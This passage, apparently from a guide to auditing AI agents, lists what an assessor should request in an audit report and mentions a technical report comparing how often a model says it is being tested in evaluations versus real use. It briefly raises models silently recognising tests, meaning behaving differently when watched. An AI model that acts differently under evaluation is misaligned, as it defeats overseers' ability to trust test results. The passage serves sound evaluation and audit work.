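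As a partial check, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use. A much higher rate in evaluations suggests that the tests look artificial. A low rate doesn't prove that the model is unaware, since it may recognize a test without mentioning it.

### What to ask for in an audit report

An assessor should ask for:

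- the exact version of the agent and predictor, the pool size, the harm limit, and any filters and retries;
- the source of the candidate pools, and whether several choices came from the same server or incident, which would make them less independent;
- the definition of a failure and the number of rounds, both written down before the test;
- the number of choices and failures, with an upper confidence limit, counting only rounds in which the agent acted;
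- separate results for each type of action and each level of severity;
- how long the tester waited for delayed harm;
- which outcomes came from real measurements and which from a simulator or another model, with evidence of how well those match reality;
- for logged data, the source of the action probabilities, the effective sample size and the largest weight;
- results from every earlier audit, including failed ones, and any reuse of their data;
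- for agents built on language models, a comparison of their behaviour in tests and in real use;
- the changes that would invalidate the result, and the date of the next audit.
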